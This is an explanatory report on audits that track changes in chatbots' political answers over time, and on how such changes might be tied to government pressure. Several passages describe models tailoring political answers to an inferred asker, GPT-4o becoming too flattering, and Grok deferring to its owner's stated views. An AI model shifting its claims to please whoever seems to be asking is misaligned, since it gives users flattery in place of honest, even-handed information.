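People outside a company can check whether its chatbot's answers have changed, even though they can't read the company's messages to and from officials. In a longitudinal audit, researchers repeatedly ask the same chatbots the same questions. They have found a small move to the right in the political answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as well as several sudden changes that nobody outside the companies can explain. But the results depend heavily on how an audit is designed, because a single sentence about who is asking can move a model's answers from left of center to right of center.

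### How to build an audit

Nobody can find out today what a chatbot would have answered last year, so researchers have to start collecting answers before the event they want to study. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, give this as a reason to question chatbots daily or weekly instead of running single audits. They add that answers often vanish when a user closes the page and increasingly depend on what the company has stored about that user.

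Auditors ask the same questions each time, and it helps to include some whose answers should not change. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked about the debate over healthcare before 2024, which no campaign event could alter. They also asked which candidate voters trusted on the economy, which could change with the polls, and added unrelated mathematics and medical questions. If answers to every kind of question shift on the same day, the company has probably changed the model, but if only the answers about the polls shift, a chatbot that searches the web may have found newer polls.

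Asking each question several times separates drift, which is change over time, from noise, which is the variation in an unchanged chatbot's answers to the same question. Noise can be large. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports that when Makhortykh and colleagues put false claims about the war in Ukraine to three chatbots in 2024, the accuracy of the answers differed between new chats for up to 53 percent of the prompts.

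Suppose a chatbot has a 40 percent chance of giving a one-sided answer. If researchers collect 100 independent answers in January and another 100 in June, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 14 points between the two months. With 1,000 answers each month, the range shrinks to about 4 points. Auditors therefore need many answers to detect small political shifts.

Researchers should also record which version of a model they tested, though a name and date may not be enough. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes "version drift", in which a company changes how it delivers a model but keeps its name, from "product drift", in which it replaces or retires the model. Facchini's audit, which was about startup funding, not politics, tested four models in September 2025. A year later, their makers had retired two, and a third was no longer available by the same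 route. The fourth kept its name and still favored founders from elite universities, but the advantage it gave them had shrunk by about a fifth.

Auditors also choose whether to test the app that the public uses or the programming interface (API), which lets software send thousands of questions automatically. Testing the app is more realistic, but Cen and colleagues decided against it. The apps limited how many questions one account could ask and might have adapted later answers to earlier chats, so the researchers would have needed new accounts every day.

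Automatic scoring is the only practical way to turn millions of answers into numbers, but people should score a sample by hand to check it, preferably without knowing which model or month each answer came from. The scorer also has to stay the same throughout the audit. If researchers use another company's chatbot to score the answers and that company updates it halfway through, they may mistake a change in the scorer for a change in the chatbot they are studying.

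### Early comparisons of ChatGPT versions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and again in June. As Facchini recounts, the same model handled mathematics, computer code and sensitive questions very differently on the two dates, and OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models. The study compared only two dates and was not mainly about politics, but the result led others to conclude that a single test of a chatbot could quickly go out of date.

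Later researchers compared the political leanings of successive model versions. In *“Turning right”?* (2025), Liu and colleagues ran the Political Compass Test, a quiz with an economic and a social scale, more than 3,000 times on several versions of ChatGPT. Newer versions scored significantly further right but stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026), Aksoy, Weber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 4,000 answers by different GPT versions.

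The Political Compass Test itself may explain part of the rightward shift that Liu and colleagues found. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, counted 36 right-leaning statements in the test and only 20 left-leaning ones. Anyone who tends to agree with the statements will therefore score slightly right of center, and a new version of ChatGPT that had only become more inclined to agree would appear to have moved right.

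Comparing versions also reveals nothing about changes that a company makes between releases. Researchers can find those only by asking the same questions frequently.

### Daily questions during the 2024 campaign

Cen and colleagues questioned 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They wrote 573 election questions and asked each in 22 forms, such as after the words "I am a Democrat" or with a request for a concise answer. This made more than 12,000 prompts, which drew over 16 million answers, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. They spent about $33,000 and used another $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google.

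To compare so many answers, they used software that converts each text into 384 numbers representing its meaning. They then measured how far each day's answer was from the same model's average answer to that question. Some models' answers drifted gradually, and others changed suddenly and stayed changed.

Three of the sudden changes were clear in the data, but only one has a known cause. On October 2 OpenAI began switching GPT-4o to a newer version, and the researchers saw a change only in that model, as they expected. Several Claude and GPT models changed on September 3, and another change appeared on September 24, but the researchers know of no update that explains either one. Because the September 3 change affected models from two competing companies, its cause could also be the software that sent the questions. GPT-4o with web search seemed to change in mid-October, but this may have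 been a false alarm caused by the study's length limit, which more of the model's answers were reaching at the time.

Most of the changes were minor. Before September 3, when asked how men and women would vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically replied that this was not possible to predict accurately. Afterwards it typically apologized and said it could not predict it. The two answers are politically the same, but the method counts the new wording as a change. A later change was more substantive. On September 24 Claude declined to predict the vote by income, and a day later it added that lower-income voters had historically leaned Democratic. Researchers can therefore use the numbers to find when answers changed, but they have to read the answers to tell whether a model moved left or right.

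The models' answers also varied from day to day when they should have been stable. Cen and colleagues set the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, to zero and gave most of the models no web access. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers still varied more than Claude 3 Haiku's.

### Refusals on particular subjects

A chatbot can change politically by declining to discuss a subject, even if its opinions stay the same. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tracked such changes with AI Watchman, a system that prompts models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 topics and counts how often they refuse. Since the passages are encyclopedic and the model only has to copy them, a refusal is probably due more to the subject than to an offensive request.

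In the summer of 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent across the models. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every subject, which matched what OpenAI had announced. The system also detected unannounced changes. GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages about Israel in August. In early September, GPT-5 started refusing passages about abortion medication while Texas legislators were passing a bill to restrict it. According to Metaxa and Engler, the rate was back to normal a week later.

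The timing is suggestive, but these spikes could come from a small number of refusals. AI Watchman has 3,121 passages in 52 categories, or about 60 per category, so one extra refusal raises the rate for a typical category by almost 2 percentage points. The test also can't detect a change in slant, because a model that copies a passage about abortion might still discuss the subject in a one-sided way.

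### Thirty-six weeks of political questions

*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, provides the most direct evidence of political drift. Every week for 36 weeks, the researchers asked leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics, drawn from real changes in regulation. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers moved measurably to the right. The researchers call the shift small overall, but it was larger on some topics and in some models, and it often coincided with the release of a new version.

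Questions about regulation suit this purpose well because they are closer than quiz statements to what people actually ask about politics. Weekly testing also showed that many of the shifts coincided with releases, which a comparison of January with September would have missed.

The models also became less certain and hedged more over the weeks, which may explain some of their shift to the right. Suppose a researcher scores a left-leaning answer as −1, a balanced or hedged one as 0 and a right-leaning one as +1. A model that gives 30 left-leaning answers, 60 balanced ones and 10 right-leaning ones averages −0.2. If it then hedges on 10 questions where it used to lean left, its average rises to −0.1, even though it makes no more right-leaning arguments than before. Conservatives who want less preaching might welcome that change, but those who want the model to argue for conservative policies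 would hardly notice it.

Brookings gave chatbots political quizzes and found that, apart from Grok, they had not changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. The two results are compatible because a short quiz can easily miss a small shift that shows up in 200 questions asked every week.

### A month with the public apps

Vasilyev, an independent researcher, tested what ordinary users see by using the consumer versions of Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, the last at two effort settings. The test ran from September 13 to October 12, 2026, in the weeks before the midterm elections. Each chatbot estimated the effect of 40 actions of the Obama, Biden and two Trump administrations, and of 15 hypothetical reforms, on Americans' well-being over 50 years, using a scale from −5 to +5. Vasilyev ran everything twice a day, each time in a new temporary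 chat, and collected 16,500 judgments.

Noise is the average size of the gap between an action's scores in the two runs on the same day. To measure drift over a given number of days, Vasilyev took every pair of dates that far apart and compared both scores from one date with both scores from the other. Suppose a chatbot gives an action +3 and +2 on Monday, and +1 and 0 two weeks later. The same-day gap is 1 on both dates. The four gaps between the dates are 2, 3, 1 and 2, which average 2, so the scores have moved by more than the noise alone would explain. An average over 40 actions and many pairs of dates is much more reliable than the result for one action, which proves little.

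| Scores compared | Average gap for presidential actions |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 points; Mistral 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, one day apart | 0.08 to 0.20 points more than on the same day |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 points; Mistral about 1.0 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 points; the two Opus settings 0.38 |

Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions every day but used the same order for both runs on a given day, so the new order, rather than drift, probably caused most of the increase from the same day to the next. From the first day to the 25th, the gap grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral. Shuffling the list therefore affected the scores about as much as the passage of more than three weeks. An auditor who changed the order between two rounds without measuring noise could have reported this effect as political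 drift.

All five setups gave the Obama and Biden administrations positive average scores and both Trump administrations negative ones, with Trump's second term lowest at −2.95. Vasilyev points out that consistent judgments are not necessarily correct, since models trained on similar text may share errors. The sample may also be biased, because Claude Opus 5 helped choose the actions and three of the five setups were versions of Claude. Still, the companies had evidently not trained these models to avoid unfavorable judgments of a sitting president.

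Vasilyev's most important finding was that three of the services changed during the month and left little or no trace of it in their apps:

- Claude Sonnet 5 normally reported that its knowledge ended in January 2026, but on six days it answered August. On those days its comments were about 16 percent longer, and it rated the reforms as less important and less contested. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name.
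- On September 27 Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its service. The most visible sign was that "incognito" mode became "Temporary chat". The chatbot's average confidence in its scores for presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and its scores moved closer to zero and to those of the other chatbots.
- On five days between September 15 and 21, Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral about all four administrations. It normally scored at most 2.5 percent of actions as zero, but on those days the share rose to 8 percent at one effort setting and 14 percent at the other. It returned to normal on September 22, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

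The change in Opus shows why frequent testing matters. A researcher who tested it only on September 14 and 16 would have concluded that Claude was becoming more cautious about politics, while one who tested it only on September 16 and 30 would have concluded the opposite. Anthropic's published system prompt for the model did not change in that period, so checking the company's public records would not have revealed either change.

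Vasilyev picked out the five unusual days after seeing the data, which makes a chance pattern look more convincing than it is. To guard against this, Vasilyev compared all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all the days after it. Eleven of 12 measures still differed significantly, so the change was probably real. The study lasted only a month, used only one English prompt for each list and did not include ChatGPT.

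### Who seems to be asking

All these audits assume that a model's answers reflect the model. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this assumption in April 2026 by changing only the information they gave six models about the person asking. They collected 30,990 responses from versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek.

Many of the questions came from Pew Research Center surveys, so the researchers knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered them. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' between 70 and 77 percent of the time. When the researchers put the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before each question, the figure fell to between 14 and 43 percent, and all six models' answers were closer to the Republicans' on most questions.

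Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat had much less effect, raising the figure to between 85 and 93 percent. On the researchers' main measure, which compares a model's answers with those of each party's supporters, the shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the difference arises because the models treat an unidentified questioner as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. They asked the models what the questioner wanted to hear on 30 of the most divisive questions. When the questioner gave no introduction, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the progressive and 19 percent for the conservative. When they asked the models to describe the unidentified questioner, 94 percent of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice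 format.

A model might instead interpret "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the effect, but argue that it can't explain all of it. They note that the models that started furthest left shifted the most to the right, which they would not expect from models with firm opinions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tested only six models, and a model that starts further left has further to move to reach the same conservative answer. The replies about what the asker wanted to hear are more persuasive, although a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong.

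The experiment also shows that the left lean is not just deference to academics. The researchers introduced some askers as an "ordinary American answering a survey", a retiree or a student with civics homework. The student got the same answers as an unidentified asker. The other two got answers further right, but by less than a tenth of the shift for the conservative Republican. A person who never mentions politics would therefore probably get answers close to those in a standard audit, while an open conservative might get very different ones. In August 2026, Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* reported similar behavior in all 21 models that another group had tested.

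If a model consistently leans left when the asker appears to be an academic, an audit that asks in the same way every week can still detect other changes. But companies also adjust how much their models flatter users, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became too flattering. If a model had been leaning left partly because it was tailoring its answers to an apparent academic, training it to flatter people less would make it score further right on the same questions. Researchers could detect this by repeating the whole audit each time for a conservative, a progressive and an unidentified asker. If only the answers to the unidentified asker changed, the model might be inferring a different kind of asker. If all three sets of answers moved in the same direction, a broader political change would be more likely.

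### The format of the question

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but they can push a model into an opinion it would not otherwise offer. Vasilyev cites Röttger and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models' political positions changed when they could answer freely. Barmettler (2026), whom Vasilyev also cites, found that models' positions on abstract statements did not predict how they would vote in actual referendums. Language may also matter, although Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) note in *Same Model, Different Politics?* that researchers who measure drift typically assume it does not.

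Answer length is another important choice. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put more than two dozen open questions to six models for the Washington Post and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter judged whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Post then asked every question five times and had a small open model from OpenAI score the answers. The model's scores matched the reporter's judgments 98 percent of the time.

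The models differed widely. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent and Grok 4.3 in 40 percent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab describes as built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

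Anthropic replied that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more room for context. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results. Thirty words is very little space for both sides of an argument about healthcare, but Gemini usually included both, so the limit did not force the other models to be one-sided. The test probably showed which argument each model puts first when it can't include everything. This matters because many people read only the first lines of an answer, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT would be equally one-sided in the several paragraphs it normally writes. Schaul also tested the models through their APIs, with a special system prompt, instead of using the apps.

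The Post's test covers only June 2026, so it can't show drift by itself. Schaul took the questions from a 2025 study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who had tried them on older models but let those models write longer answers. If the newer models look more one-sided than the older ones, nobody can tell whether the models have changed or the shorter answers made them look that way.

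## Tying a shift in answers to government pressure

An audit can show that a chatbot's answers changed after an official complained, but not that the complaint caused the change. In their monitoring, Metaxa and Engler found that GPT-5 refused more prompts related to abortion while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, but they write that such data "cannot prove a definitive causal link". Attributing a measured change to a particular cause requires either a comparison that rules out other causes or documents from inside the company, and both are scarce for chatbots.

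### What else can move an answer

The most common alternative explanation is a new version of the model. The shift to the right in *Changing Tunes* often coincided with releases, which can change a model's politics unintentionally. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same small model, Llama-3-3B, on two popular public datasets and tracked its answers about immigration. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, neutrality hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points, although Alpaca was designed to teach models to follow instructions, not to make them favor immigration. The WildChat result is probably due to GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers in that dataset and tended to stay neutral.

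News can also change answers. In *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, Kulp (2025) notes that the models' associations between candidates and certain traits shifted during the 2024 campaign.

Web search makes a chatbot's answers even more dependent on outside events. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study that the organization Convovo led with Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh. The researchers told each model to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. When the researchers switched off web search for 30 races, GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, but Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Grok's lean therefore came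 mostly from what it searched for and found, including a conservative Christian voter guide that it cited in 39 percent of its answers. If that guide went offline, Grok's recommendations could change even if neither xAI nor any official did anything.

Companies may also change their models' answers to please customers. Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models. On 18 of 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. A developer that wants to sell to both groups has a reason to move its models' answers toward the center even if no official asks it to.

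Private lawsuits could have a similar effect. If a politician sued over a model's false claim that they had committed a crime, as Senator Blackburn could have done over Gemma's output, the company might train its model to avoid claims about named politicians. An auditor would then record more refusals on political questions.

Several officials may be pressing a company at once. The Spokesman-Review describes the House inquiry of March 2025, Missouri's letters and Trump's order as parts of one fight over chatbots' politics. On the day of the order, Senator Markey's office published a letter urging companies to resist it. An audit comparing answers from February and August could not separate the effects of these influences.

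### Grok's changes under its owner

A chatbot's owner can also change its politics, and Grok is the best-documented example. In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier. Elon Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. PolitiFact reports that he asked X users for claims that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. Many of the replies were false, including one that denied that secondhand smoke exposure exists. By July 8, according to Fortune (2025), Grok had new instructions to assume that some media information is biased.

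The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the Times tested the effect of such instructions. Reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 under the May 16 prompt, but named the left under the July 6 prompt, which told it to be politically incorrect.

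Musk had only partial control over Grok's answers. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right by July 11, especially on government and the economy, but about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

This replay is much stronger evidence than a comparison of two dates, because the reporters asked the same questions and changed the instructions themselves. A business version of Grok that they tested, which runs without those instructions, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The reporters could restore an old prompt but not necessarily the old model, so the replay shows how the prompts affect answers but may not show exactly what users saw in May.

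xAI's own statements also point to the prompt. In a post that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout* reproduces, the company said that someone had changed the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. After the May incident it began publishing Grok's prompts. Willison (2025) links to a change of July 15 that told Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of its makers' stated beliefs. xAI explained that when users asked Grok for its opinion, it had been searching for what Musk or the company had said.

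These changes happened within weeks of Missouri's letters of July 9 and Trump's order of July 23. But Andrew Bailey had not written to xAI, Trump had not yet signed the order, and, according to the public record, the prompt changed soon after Musk complained. Musk had worked in the Trump administration that spring, but no official request for any of the changes has come to light. An auditor who tested Grok only in June and August could easily have concluded that the officials caused its move to the right.

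Outsiders could probably detect such changes even if xAI stopped publishing its prompts. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) collected two batches of a model's answers to the same questions, converted the answers into numbers representing their meaning, and measured the gap between the two averages. They then shuffled answers between the batches to see how often chance produced a gap that large. With Grok 4's real system prompt, the method flagged all 37 pairs of batches in which the prompt differed and none of the 13 in which it was the same. However, the method can't show whether Musk or a government official wanted the change.

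### Before and after a demand

An interrupted time series is a long run of measurements with an event in the middle, such as the day an official sends a demand. Researchers extend the earlier trend past the event and check whether the later answers depart from it. Vasilyev used a simpler version to compare Claude Opus 5 before and after the release of Opus 5.5. This involved splitting the 30 days at random a million times to see how often the gap was at least as large as the observed one. Researchers could use the same test to compare answers before and after an official's letter.

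The method assumes that the old pattern would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time. But in 2025, Bailey wrote to the companies on July 9, Trump signed his order two weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks after that. A sudden change in ChatGPT's answers in August could be due to any of these.

Companies can also act before a rule takes effect. NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump* cites a Wall Street Journal report on the planned order, published the Thursday before Trump signed it. Contractors could read the General Services Administration's draft AI clause seven months before the final version became mandatory. If a developer adjusted its model early, the model's answers would not shift on the official date, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the rule had no effect. They could start the comparison earlier, perhaps at the November 2024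 election, but a longer period would include more new model versions and news events that could also change the answers.

An average score may also miss a change. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the average position stayed flat, even though the newer model had stopped adjusting its answers on abortion to suit liberal users but still adjusted them for conservatives.

Evidence from only two points in time is much weaker. Valerie Wirtschafter gave several chatbots political quizzes. She writes in Nextgov's *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 4 answered readily and at length, while Sonnet 4.5 called its refusal to pick a side "a firm boundary". Trump signed his order between the two releases, so the timing is consistent with government pressure. But Anthropic had been training its models for even-handedness since early 2024, and any other difference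 between the two versions could also explain the refusals.

*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) offers even less evidence. It mentions the order and then reports, as an anecdote, that GPT-5 and Claude 4 differed from their predecessors in political forthrightness and expressions of compassion. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, two months before the order, so the order cannot have caused the change in Claude.

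### Targeted and untargeted topics

A difference-in-differences analysis compares the change in a group that an event should affect with the change in a group that it shouldn't. If officials complained about a model's answers on race and immigration, researchers could use its answers on farm subsidies and space policy as the comparison. The effect of anything that changed all the answers equally, such as a new version that hedges more, would cancel out.

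Suppose researchers score answers from −1 (left) to 1 (right), with 100 questions in each group:

| Topics | Average in January | Average in June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | −0.30 | −0.22 | +0.08 |
| Others | −0.25 | −0.20 | +0.05 |

The targeted topics moved 0.03 further to the right. But the changes vary a great deal from question to question, and some questions will have moved left. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.30 in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.30²/100 + 0.30²/100), or about 0.042, which is larger than the difference itself. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.11, so the data are consistent with a small effect in the opposite direction as well as a fairly large effect, and they do not establish a real difference between the groups.

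To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03 at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.30² / 0.03², or about 1,570 questions in each group. *Changing Tunes* used 200 questions in total. Metaxa and Engler found that a reliable result takes 15 to 25 repeats of each prompt. Asking every question in both groups 20 times on each of the two dates would require about 125,600 answers from each chatbot. That is feasible, since Cen and colleagues collected far more in 2024.

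Small samples cause this problem in real studies too. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models on 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

Asking more questions would make the 0.03 estimate more precise, but it would not rule out other causes. The method assumes that both groups of answers would have shifted equally without the pressure. Officials tend to complain about subjects that are already in the news and that customers argue about, so answers on those subjects might have shifted more anyway.

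Pressure could also affect the comparison topics. As Graham and colleagues found with economics questions, training on one subject can shift answers on others. If a developer retrained its model on race and immigration to satisfy officials, its answers on farm subsidies might shift too. In the invented example, pressure could have caused the whole 0.08 shift on targeted topics and the 0.05 shift on the others, but the calculation would show an effect of only 0.03.

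### Other comparisons

Researchers could also compare American contractors with foreign developers that sell nothing to federal agencies. This assumes that American pressure doesn't reach the foreign developers and that, without it, both groups' models would have changed in the same way. Neither assumption is safe, because foreign developers want American customers and may train on text that American chatbots wrote, as the WildChat experiment illustrates. Their own governments may also influence their models. Timoneda notes that China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values".

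There are also very few companies to compare. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) used four American and four Chinese models to test whether the gap between refusals of political and other sensitive prompts depended on a model's country. The gap differed by an estimated 18.4 percentage points between the two countries' models, but about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least as large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the estimate fell to about −1 point. Adding thousands of prompts would not help much, because the comparison would still depend on eight models.

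Researchers can use a frozen open-weight model to check their own measurements. They download the model, keep its weights, settings and hardware the same, and ask it the same questions every week. If its scores change, the cause is the scoring or the software. Such a check would have helped Cen and colleagues on September 3, 2024, when several Claude and GPT models changed for no known reason. If a frozen model's scores had also changed, they could have attributed the shift to their software. The check cannot show how ChatGPT would have answered without official pressure, because a frozen model never gets new training data or a new version.

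Comparing the government and public editions of a model could reveal separate instructions, as a comparison with the business version of Grok did for xAI's prompts. But this method assumes that the public edition is free of official influence, so it would miss a change to their shared model.

Researchers also need access to the government edition and need to know what instructions each version carries. Begeek reported that, in the Convovo study, a request to Grok's programming interface contained about 1,240 extra tokens (words or word fragments) that the researchers could not see or remove. These may have been hidden instructions. The public apps also refused to recommend candidates when the programming interfaces did not.

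### What documents add

Documents can show why a company acted, which no set of answers can. Each kind covers a different part of the story.

A change log gives the date and exact wording of a change. The Times could run its test because xAI had published its prompts, and without them Musk's complaints would have been much weaker evidence. But a log rarely gives the reason for a change, and a company chooses what to publish. Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days in September 2026 without any change in its published system prompt.

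Internal emails can show why a company changed its chatbot's answers. Suppose an employee wrote on July 10, 2025, "Missouri's letter is in, so stop ranking presidents until legal has looked at it", and the log showed a new instruction the next day. That would be very strong evidence that the letter prompted the change. If instead an email from June 20 had already scheduled the same instruction, the letter could not have caused it. Similar timing undermined much of the plaintiffs' case in Murthy, because Facebook had tightened some of its rules before the White House contacted it.

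Emails can still leave it unclear how much each of several motives mattered. For example, a Facebook executive blamed both the administration and others for the removal of posts about a laboratory leak.

Contract files could show what an agency demanded, and perhaps that the vendor corrected the government's version of the model. They might include a notice that an answer broke the neutrality terms, the government's test results and the vendor's reply. A researcher would still need the public model's log to learn whether the public model changed too.

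Testimony is most useful when the witness made the decision and faces a penalty for lying. The Rhode Island book distributor testified that he had pulled the listed books to avoid going to court. The statement Alphabet's lawyers sent to Congress in 2025 is weaker evidence because the company wanted federal contracts and 20 of its employees had testified otherwise.

The public has almost none of this for the chatbot disputes of 2025. The House inquiry that began that March asked for companies' communications with the Biden administration, so it was not designed to reveal pressure from the administration then in office.

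### Three cases on one scale

The evidence that officials changed a chatbot's answers can be:

- **absent**, if nobody has shown that the answers changed
- **weak**, if they changed at a plausible time but other causes explain the change about as well
- **strong**, if the company soon made the change that officials had requested and other causes fit less well
- **conclusive**, if records or testimony also show that the company would not have made the change otherwise

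The Rhode Island distributor's testimony would count as conclusive. None of the three main American chatbot cases does.

| Case | Change in the answers | Link to officials | Main rival cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's voting information, August 2024 | A visible line sending users to Vote.gov | A public request 16 days earlier; X told the officials about the change | Bad press | Strong |
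| Missouri's letters, July 2025 | None shown | No public reply from the four companies | None needed without a change | Absent |
| Federal order, July 2025 | A small move to the right in some audits; more refusals from one Claude model | Companies published neutrality tests but did not give the order as the reason | New versions, user demand, other officials | Weak |

The Grok correction's grade is based on letters rather than an audit. X adopted nearly the same remedy that the election officials had proposed, then reported back to them. Government pressure explains this better than bad press does, though bad press could also have prompted the fix. An internal message giving X's reason could raise the grade to conclusive.

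It is unclear whether the Missouri letters changed the chatbots' answers, because the conservative group behind the complaint ran its test on only one day, in June 2025, and no comparable series of tests from before and after the letters has been found. The companies may have changed the ranking of presidents, left it alone or told their chatbots to stop giving one. Their logs would quickly show which they did.

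The effect of the federal order is harder to judge because it targeted a whole industry. The Decoder concludes from the Washington Post's test of June 2026 that Trump's push against "woke" AI has not changed the chatbots' left-leaning slant so far. Most of the models still leaned left in the test, which rules out a dramatic effect but not a small one, since they might have leaned further left without the order.

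## Proposals to expose or limit pressure, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders can't tell whether Missouri's letters or Trump's order changed any chatbot's answers, mainly because companies and officials keep the relevant records private. Most of the remedies proposed since then would make some of those records public. A Senate bill would also let people sue federal officials who coerce AI companies.

### The missing right to damages

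The Senate Commerce Committee held two hearings on jawboning in October 2025 under its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz. The committee gave both hearings a title accusing "Uncle Sam" of pushing technology companies into silencing Americans. Witnesses criticized officials of both parties, including Brendan Carr, for his threat over Jimmy Kimmel.

At the second hearing, Will Creeley, legal director of the free-speech group FIRE, told senators that targets of censorship can't recover money from federal officials who violate the First Amendment (Creeley, 2025, *Testimony of Will Creeley*). The NRA could at least seek damages from Maria Vullo because she worked for a state, although immunity ultimately protected her. People suing federal officials usually have to ask for an injunction instead, so they must show that the pressure is likely to continue. The plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri failed partly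 because they couldn't show this. *Wyden, Cruz Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, adds that courts dismiss cases when officials leave office or administrations change.

Injunctions sometimes work. Calvert describes a May 2026 order that stops the Trump administration from pressing Facebook and Apple to suppress a group and an app for sharing sightings of immigration agents. According to Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026), which links to its report on the case, the administration had bragged about its demand on Fox News. This helped the plaintiffs, who would have had much less evidence if officials had made the same demand quietly.

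### Cruz and Wyden's bill

Cruz and Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the *JAWBONE Act* in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. It would bar federal agencies and employees from coercing, or trying to coerce, a broadcaster, online platform or AI provider into taking a "content action". For AI, that includes "adding, altering, or removing information generated or provided" by a system, so changing a chatbot's ranking of presidents in response to a demand would count.

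The bill defines "information" as lawful expression that the First Amendment protects. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* doubted whether a chatbot's words are speech, and if an appeals court shared those doubts, the bill might cover very few AI outputs. Cruz and Wyden could close this gap by dropping the constitutional test for AI and listing the unlawful material they want to exclude.

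Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation could sue for compensation, legal costs and a court order, but not for punitive damages. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. Because an attempt is enough for a violation, a developer could sue over a threat it had resisted.

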